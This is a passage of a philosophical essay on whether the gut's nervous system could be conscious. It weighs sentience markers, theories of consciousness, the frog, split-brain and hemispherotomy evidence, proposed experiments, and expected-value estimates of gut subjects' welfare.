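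The gut's best-documented marker is its sensitised response to injury, shown in experiments with cholera toxin and inflamed intestine. But when Birch and his colleagues reviewed the evidence on crabs and octopuses for the British government in 2021, their criterion for learning required associative learning. Habituation and sensitisation were not enough, so the gut's sensitised responses would not have counted towards that criterion.

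Opioid effects are also easy to show in isolated gut. In the 1950s the pharmacologist William Paton stimulated the nerves of isolated guinea pig intestine and found that morphine weakened the resulting contractions and reduced the amount of acetylcholine the nerves released. Enteric neurons also make their own opioids, and opioid painkillers cause constipation largely by acting on these neurons. However, Hasler lists the marker as "opioid-modulated analgesia", and analgesia means pain relief. Morphine slows a healthy gut as well as an injured one, so its effect on contractions is not evidence that there was any pain to relieve. An animal seeking out the drug only when injured would be better evidence of pain.

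Conditioning is the marker that would help Hasler's case most, but nobody has clearly shown it in an isolated gut.

Flexible trade-offs are harder to judge. In the standard example, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel shocked hermit crabs inside their shells. The crabs more readily abandoned a kind of shell they disliked than one they preferred, as if weighing the shock against the shell's value. An isolated gut responds flexibly to stretch, but that isn't a trade-off between harm and benefit.

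Researchers could test this more closely by putting an irritant and varying amounts of a nutrient into an isolated segment of gut. If the segment tolerated more of the irritant when more of the nutrient was present, it would be behaving somewhat like the crabs. Even then, simple addition of excitation and inhibition might explain the result. Bacteria also swim according to the balance of attractive and repellent chemicals around them.

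### Would Birch admit the gut?

Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates, octopuses, many crabs and adult insects as candidates. Snails, spiders and nematode worms do not meet this standard, so he classes them as "investigation priorities", for which further research could plausibly change the verdict.

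The ENS doesn't meet Birch's standard for a sentience candidate. Nematodes can learn to associate a smell or a temperature with food, which is more than anyone has shown in an isolated gut, and Birch doesn't count them as candidates. The ENS also has trouble with his second condition, because we couldn't tell whether a precaution worked. To protect a patient's bowel from possible suffering, a surgeon could numb it as well as putting the patient to sleep, but there is no agreed sign of distress in the bowel that would show whether this had helped.

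If serious scientists' support for IIT were enough on its own to make experience in the gut a realistic possibility, the liver would be a candidate too. Birch also allows other kinds of evidence, such as attention, working memory and planning, but nobody has shown these in the gut either.

The gut has a better claim to be an investigation priority. People affect guts on a large scale through surgery, transplants and experiments, and Hasler's proposed tests could in principle produce stronger evidence. Whether they could plausibly produce enough is a matter of judgement. The gut's claim is weak without a clear demonstration of conditioning in an isolated colon, which would make it much stronger.

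### Do several theories add up to a case?

Hasler argues that gut consciousness is more plausible because the idea "survives scrutiny from several" theories "at once". This agreement is weak support because the favourable theories are easy to satisfy. Livers and bacteria also satisfy IIT, thermostats satisfy predictive processing, and the spinal cord satisfies the loose version of recurrent processing. The stricter theories either rule out gut consciousness or require evidence that nobody has yet collected.

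| Theory or approach | What it requires | Verdict on the gut by itself | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | The highest integration among competing sets of neurons | Probably conscious, as one subject or as many tiny ones | Admits almost everything; nobody can calculate the scores |
| Global workspace | Competition, ignition and broadcast | No evidence that it qualifies | May explain access rather than experience |
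| Recurrent processing | Signals that loop back to earlier stages | Passes a loose version, but there is no evidence for the strict one | Unclear what kind of loop is enough |
| Higher-order theories | Representation of one's own states | Fails on present evidence | May exclude babies and many animals |
| Predictive processing | Prediction and correction of errors | Passes a loose version, but real inference is unproven | Fits thermostats |
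| Unlimited associative learning | Open-ended learning | No evidence of it | Experience might exist without it |
| Solms | Felt needs, registered in the upper brainstem | Not a subject; a source of the person's feelings | The brainstem may be necessary for feeling without producing it |
| Damasio | A loop between body and brain | Not a subject; possibly part of the person's feelings | Unclear whether the body is part of the feeling or a cause of it |
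| Birch's markers | A realistic possibility of sentience, with evidence rich enough to guide precautions | Not a candidate; at most an investigation priority | Researchers chose the markers for whole animals |

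## Whether one body could hold a second subject

Physiologists were arguing about whether the spinal cord held a second subject long before anyone proposed one in the gut. The argument began with Eduard Pflüger's experiment on decapitated frogs. In *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, the philosopher Alexander Klein (2016) describes how laboratories repeated it. The experimenter hung a brainless frog from a hook, touched its thigh with paper dipped in acid and noted which foot it used to wipe the acid away. After rinsing the frog and waiting five minutes, the experimenter cut off that foot and applied the acid again. The frog usually wiped with a different foot, or rubbed its thigh against something nearby.

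Pflüger took the change of foot as a sign that the spinal cord was conscious. If he was right, cutting the cord off from the brain might leave both of them conscious.

A later experiment is hard to reconcile with Rudolf Lotze's reply that the cord was only repeating old routines. The experimenter laid a brainless frog on its back, held one leg straight up and put acid on that leg. The frog raised its other leg into the same odd position and wiped the acid off, a movement few frogs can have practised. It could do this even with only its spinal cord left.

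The English critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes, who sided with Pflüger, argued from these results that a decapitated frog will show any behaviour we choose as the sign of feeling. He concluded that either decapitated frogs feel, or we have no reason to think that intact frogs do.

Lewes exaggerated what the frogs could do. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres can still jump and swim when prodded, but it does nothing unprompted, and someone has to put food in its throat. Cuts made lower down remove more abilities. Still, these losses show only that a decapitated frog is less likely to feel anything than an intact one. Klein argues that the experiments established what a frog could do without each part of its brain, but not, at least directly, whether the spinal cord felt anything. The dispute ended around 1900, when one side's assumptions had proved more useful for research.

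Researchers could run a similar test on an isolated gut, because a gut can get rid of an irritant either by pushing it along or by flushing it out with fluid. They could paralyse the muscle and see whether the gut secreted more fluid than usual. If it did, that would resemble the frog switching feet, and people could have the same argument about what it meant.

### Minds inside minds

Eric Schwitzgebel has raised a more general puzzle, the nesting problem. Suppose consciousness depends on some feature, such as sharing information widely or monitoring one's own states. A whole animal may have that feature, but so may some of its parts and groups such as companies and nations. One of his examples of a part is the enteric nervous system, and he asks whether it might have a stream of experience separate from the animal's, or one that contributes to the animal's. These possibilities closely match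 Hasler's two theses.

A theorist can accept extra subjects within one body, add requirements that only whole animals meet, or forbid one conscious system inside another, as the exclusion rule of integrated information theory does. Schwitzgebel thinks every option has consequences that seem bizarre.

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, assess an argument for accepting the extra subjects. It has two premises:

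1. The isolation premise: some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. The nesting premise: a part that would be conscious alone is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

If both are true, a brain contains hidden experiences, which the person who talks to us cannot detect or report.

A thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1978 supports the nesting premise. He imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and having them spend an hour copying the workings of one person's mind. Block meant this as an objection to theories that would count the whole arrangement as conscious. But if it were conscious, the people with the radios would surely not lose their own consciousness just because they had taken on this job, so being part of a conscious system would not stop something from being conscious itself.

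The nesting premise matters less for the gut than for a part of the brain. On the causal reading of the contributory thesis, the gut sends signals to the system that has the person's experience but is not part of that system. If the gut were conscious too, there would be two connected subjects, which is no more puzzling than two people holding hands. A gut subject depends on the nesting premise only if the constitutive reading is right and gut activity is part of the person's experience.

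The main obstacle to arguing that the gut is a second subject is the premise that it would have experience in isolation. Physiologists have kept isolated guts alive for more than a century, so they know a good deal about what a gut does alone. But an isolated colon that moves a pellet along may do so without feeling it.

### Why the isolation premise is doubtful

Fischer and colleagues consider the isolation premise unlikely, partly because of how researchers test theories of consciousness. Researchers usually compare brain activity when people report an experience with activity when they don't. They might find, for example, that signals looping back to earlier visual areas reliably accompany reports of seeing, but this fact about human brains wouldn't explain why anything has experiences. Fischer and colleagues point out that if we treated such a correlation as an explanation, we could argue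 that electrons are conscious, because an electron influences other particles and they influence it back. Many arguments that the gut satisfies a theory of consciousness overextend the theory in a similar way.

This objection has limits, because researchers also use evidence from humans to judge whether other mammals feel. But we have far more independent reasons to think that a rat feels than that an isolated gut does, since a rat's brain resembles ours and the animal learns, makes choices and tends its wounds.

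The other reason concerns functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. On this view, a state is pain because of how it relates to the senses, other mental states and behaviour. A piece of human brain with as many neurons as a fruit fly therefore need not be conscious, even if the fly is, because the piece of brain evolved to do one job within a larger system rather than to run a whole animal.

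This objection applies only partly to the gut, which has its own sensors, muscles and glands and so resembles a small animal more closely than an arbitrary piece of cortex does. But the gut doesn't look for food, avoid predators or find a mate. Fischer and colleagues also suspect that felt pleasure and pain depend on abilities such as selective attention, executive control, and approach and avoidance that go beyond reflexes. Nobody has shown any of these in an isolated gut.

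The philosopher Luke Roelofs replied that the isolation premise needs no supporting theory in the case of a cerebral hemisphere, because people who have had one removed can say that they are conscious. But they do so with the help of the midbrain and other structures that both hemispheres normally share, so two conscious hemispheres in an ordinary brain would overlap. Roelofs sees no good reason to rule out overlap, but thinks that allowing it may mean there is no definite number of subjects.

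One of the three authors agreed about overlap, but answered that an extra subject or two in each brain would make little difference to the team's question of how to divide resources between helping humans and helping animals. An extra subject would matter a great deal to the question about the gut, but the evidence from hemispheres doesn't apply there, because a person with one hemisphere can tell us about their experience and a gut can't.

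### The case against a second subject

Most people assume that each body has one subject of experience. Hasler distinguishes three things this could mean. Access unity means that a single system can report and act on all the contents of experience. Phenomenal unity means that a subject has its experiences together, as when someone tastes tea while listening to rain. Unity of subject means that the body has exactly one experiencer.

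Access unity clearly fails for the gut, since most of what the gut detects never reaches the person, and this troubles no one. The person's experiences could also be unified with one another even if the gut had experiences of its own. Only unity of subject therefore contradicts the partial-subject thesis, and whether a body has only one subject is the question in dispute. Feeling like a single person isn't evidence for unity of subject, since introspection would not reveal a gut subject.

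A better argument for there being only one subject is that the gut's known circuits explain much of what it does, and assuming a second subject would not explain the rest any better.

The lack of evidence for valence is another serious problem. Even if the gut consciously sensed that it was stretched, the sensation might not be unpleasant. People with pain asymbolia, a rare effect of brain damage, say they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Gottlieb concludes that withdrawing from a harmful stimulus is not enough to show valence. Researchers usually look for trade-offs as well, but Gottlieb cites work suggesting that the worm *C. elegans* makes them too, and he assumes the worm feels nothing. Nobody has yet demonstrated a trade-off in an isolated gut.

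Unconscious processing can also be very capable. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point accurately to objects they say they can't see, a condition called blindsight. If the brain can do this without conscious sight, the gut can presumably move food along without feeling anything.

Someone who believes in hidden experiences can reply that blindsight shows only that the person doesn't see the object, and that some other part of the brain might. This is a fair reply, but it applies equally to every other process we call unconscious. If hidden subjects are that common, the gut's sophistication no longer makes it special. Parsimony and the lack of evidence for valence are therefore stronger objections than the appeal to unity.

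### Split-brain patients

Split-brain patients are the best reason to doubt that every human body must hold exactly one subject. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres connecting the cerebral hemispheres, to stop severe seizures from spreading. In the classic experiments, researchers briefly showed a patient a picture of an object, such as a spoon, to the left of where the patient was looking, so that only the right hemisphere received it. The patient reported seeing nothing, because the left hemisphere controls speech in most patients. But the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out a spoon by touch.

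In 2018 the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argued that a split-brain patient contains two subjects. As Gottlieb summarises it, she starts from the claim that each hemisphere can support experience by itself. After the surgery, the patient can't report or reason about the contents of both hemispheres together. Schechter infers that no one has the two sets of experiences together, so there are two points of view and therefore two subjects.

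The philosopher Tim Bayne rejects the inference to two subjects, because a person might have two experiences together without being able to report them together. Others think there are two subjects only during experiments that give the hemispheres different information. The experimental evidence is also less clear than it once seemed. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could respond with either hand to things anywhere in their field of view, although they couldn't compare things on opposite sides.

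Gottlieb's credence that a split-brain patient has two subjects is at most 0.1. If we are that doubtful about a hemisphere that can recognise a spoon and direct a hand to it, we should be much more doubtful about the gut. But the long disagreement over split-brain patients shows that we cannot rule out a subject in the gut just by saying that one body obviously has one subject.

### Disconnected hemispheres

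After split-brain surgery, both hemispheres can still sense the world and move the body. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) consider more extreme cases, in which sensory input doesn't shape a conscious state and movement can't express it. They suggest that these "islands of awareness" might occur in brains kept alive outside the skull, in organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) and after an operation called hemispherotomy.

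In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, leaving the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected hemisphere is a useful comparison for a gut without its outside nerves because neither can report any experience, although the gut can still sense food and contract.

Brain scans have not ruled out experience in these hemispheres. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found activity resembling that of patients in a minimally conscious state. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found the default-mode network, a set of brain regions that are active together during daydreaming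 and remembering, in the isolated hemispheres of the eight patients whose damage was limited enough for the analysis. The researchers consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

Electrical recordings are less encouraging. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined ten children who were awake, before surgery and between seven months and nearly three years after it. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere and three those of a large part of one. The team measured how the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises:

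power is proportional to frequency<sup>*e*</sup>

The exponent *e* is negative. Doubling the frequency halves the power if *e* is −1 and cuts it to an eighth if *e* is −3. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Its typical values there matched those of deep sleep in recordings from 44 healthy children, while values from the other side of the brain stayed closest to those of wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. They add that networks like the one Bauer and colleagues found can also persist in deep sleep, coma and anaesthesia, so finding one is weak evidence of experience.

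Sleep-like activity doesn't prove that experience is absent, though. In studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from non-REM sleep said they had experienced nothing in only 22 to 50 per cent of cases. In a larger survey, the figure was about 70 per cent for the deepest stage. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of more wakeful activity.

The healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections to the other side, but its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slowing to the loss of signals from deeper structures such as the thalamus, which split-brain surgery leaves intact. So a hemisphere may be able to support experience without the other hemisphere but not without those deeper structures.

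A human hemisphere has billions of neurons and belongs to a brain that certainly supports experience, yet isolating it seems to remove most or all signs of experience. This counts against the expectation that isolated nervous tissue would be conscious. The gut keeps working without signals from the brainstem, so it may not need them in the way a hemisphere does. But measuring the gut's exponent wouldn't settle this, because the measure describes the activity of a cortex.

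### Sharing an experience

A body might also contain something between one subject and two. Hasler uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that integration comes in degrees, so an octopus need not contain exactly one subject or exactly nine. Gottlieb adds that Godfrey-Smith allows feelings to be partly unified. When an arm acts separately from the rest of the octopus, there may be two subjects for a while who share a single pain.

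If partial unity applied to the gut, a cramp could belong to both the person and the gut. Thoughts would belong only to the person, and the detection of bile, if it felt like anything, only to the gut. The constitutive reading and the partial-subject thesis could then both be true, because the same burst of activity in the colon could be part of two subjects' experience. Hasler suggests something similar, a field of experience that brain and gut produce jointly, but says he can't yet defend it.

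A cramp shared by the person and the gut is hard to make sense of. If the person is listening to music, they feel the cramp while hearing the music, whereas the gut feels the cramp without the music. If the music affects how the cramp feels, it is unclear how a single cramp could feel both ways. It would be simpler to say that the colon's activity causes one cramp in the person and another in the gut. Partial unity complicates the question of whether there is one subject or two, but it isn't evidence that the gut feels anything.

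### Hasler's five tests

Hasler proposes five kinds of research to tell his two theses apart. Both could be true, so the useful comparison is between the partial-subject thesis and the default view that only the person feels anything. The table gives the predictions roughly as Hasler sees them.

| Test | What researchers would measure | If only the person feels | If the gut feels too |
|---|---|---|---|
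| Separate information | Which differences the gut detects, such as those between bile acids, and which of them appear in vagal and spinal signals | Nobody feels what stays in the gut | The gut may feel some of what stays there |
| Disconnection | Sensitisation, conditioning, opioid effects and flexible responses in a gut without its outside nerves | These markers may collapse | These markers survive |
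| Conflict | Whether the gut weighs its own signals against one another but not against the person's wishes | One system weighs everything, or the gut only supplies a signal | The gut makes its own combined evaluation |
| Integration | How integrated the gut is alone and together with the brain | The gut has no peak of integration of its own | The gut has its own peak |
| Separate drug effects | Markers in the gut as its dose changes while the brain's stays constant | The markers depend on the brain's response | The markers follow the gut's dose |

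The information test could show which gut states are candidates for a separate experience, but not whether the gut experiences them. A kidney also responds to differences that it never signals to the brain, and on the default view, nobody feels them. Hasler thinks the contributory thesis leaves such information in the gut "unaccounted for", but a theory of experience doesn't have to account for processes that nobody experiences. The partial-subject thesis could still be true even if every signal reached the brain, since the gut and the person could both feel the same stretch.

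Disconnection experiments are further along, because sensitisation and opioid effects already survive in isolated gut. This would not persuade a sceptic, just as the purposeful wiping of Pflüger's frogs did not persuade most physiologists. The disconnected hemispheres raise the opposite difficulty, because tissue that supports experience in an intact brain may stop doing so once it loses the right inputs. The connected gut might therefore have feelings even if the markers disappeared from an isolated gut.

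Hasler's examples for the conflict test are foods that a person wants but the gut reliably rejects, and nausea at a food the person knows is safe. He accepts that conflict alone proves nothing, because a single person can want both to eat a cake and to lose weight. Researchers would need to show that the gut balances several of its own signals independently of the person's priorities. For example, they could put different mixtures of a nutrient and an irritant into an animal's intestine, then see whether hunger changed the balance between accepting and expelling them.

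If hunger made no difference, the gut would have an evaluation of its own, and that would be interesting new evidence. But a process can be unaffected by what a person knows without being a second subject. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, and few people infer from this that there is a second viewer inside the head.

The integration test depends on integrated information theory. Nobody can calculate the theory's scores for a gut, so researchers would need substitute measures. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen criticise the plan to use such measures on isolated brain tissue in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* They note that researchers validated the measures in people and animals by comparing them with other accepted signs of consciousness. In a gut, a high score might show only that its activity was complex.

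Drugs that stay out of the brain make the last test practical, but we would learn little about feeling from its result. Loperamide, a common treatment for diarrhoea, acts on opioid receptors in the gut and barely enters the brain at normal doses. It slows the gut, so at least one opioid effect depends on the dose there. We would expect this on the default view too, because a drug can change a reflex that nobody feels. Hasler would measure a wider set of markers, but each could be explained the same way.

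Hasler concedes that perhaps no observation can settle the matter. If so, we face the old problem of other minds, in an organ whose behaviour is even harder to interpret than an animal's.

### Counting subjects and their welfare

If guts could suffer, the moral stakes would be large, because there are more than eight billion human guts and many more in farmed animals. Bowel disease, surgery and experiments on isolated intestine would matter for the gut's sake as well as the person's or animal's.

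People who want to do the most good often multiply the size of a possible benefit by its probability, so even an unlikely subject counts for something. Fischer and colleagues show how quickly this can add up. Suppose there is one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. A human brain would then hold about 400 such subjects. If we give only 0.2 credence to each of the two premises, the expected number for the human brain is still about 17:

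0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

With 168 million neurons, the human gut is not quite big enough for one subject of that size. But some insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, and if groups that small could be conscious, the gut could contain 16,800 of them. For the gut, the sum is:

expected subjects per person = 1 + *p* × *n*

The 1 stands for the person, *p* is the credence that the gut contains any subjects, and *n* is the number it would contain if it does. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. For tiny subjects, *p* also depends on a third uncertain claim, that groups of 10,000 neurons can be conscious.

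| Hypothesis | Credence in each claim | *p* | *n* | Expected subjects per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gut subject | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 | 1.0025 |
| One gut subject | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Many tiny gut subjects | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 16,800 | 3.1 |
| Many tiny gut subjects | 0.2 | 0.008 | 16,800 | 135.4 |

Across eight billion people, even the first row gives an expected 20 million gut subjects. There is roughly a 1 in 400 chance that almost everyone has one and a 399 in 400 chance that nobody does, so the actual number is unlikely to be near 20 million.

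The larger totals come mostly from the assumption about size, which gives more reason to worry about tiny subjects in the brain, or in the mites that live on the body, than in the gut. With the same credences, Fischer and colleagues get 1,076 and 68,801 expected subjects for a human brain. They also note that the mites on one person's body together have about 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain, which is five times as many as the gut has.

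Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on such totals for now. The credences are low, and a new argument could easily change them. Someone could also invent an opposite theory, on which smaller systems have the most intense feelings because they have no way to calm them. Some of the argument's supporters assume that hidden subjects suffer when the person reports pain, but there is little reason to expect this of the gut, since a person can have a headache while their digestion is normal.

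The biggest obstacle to practical advice is that nobody knows what a gut subject would like or dislike. Opioid painkillers slow the gut, for example, which a gut subject might find either restful or unpleasant. Suppose we have a credence of 0.01 in a gut subject, and the drug would make it better or worse off by 10 units. If both are equally likely, the expected effect is:

0.01 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) = 0

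Raising the credence from 0.01 to 0.5 would still give an expected effect of zero, but evidence about valence would change the result. If the drug were 80 per cent likely to be unpleasant for the gut, the expected effect would be −0.06 units, which a doctor could in principle weigh against the patient's relief.

Injury and inflammation sensitise the gut's neurons, so a gut subject, if one exists, may be more likely to find inflammation bad than good. Patients with inflamed bowels already want treatment, so this guess wouldn't change what doctors do. It would matter more where the person's interests and the gut's might conflict, as with opioids, or where there is no person to consider, as with a mouse colon in a dish. A researcher could add a local anaesthetic to the dish as a precaution, but the drug would also block the nerve activity the experiment is meant to study.
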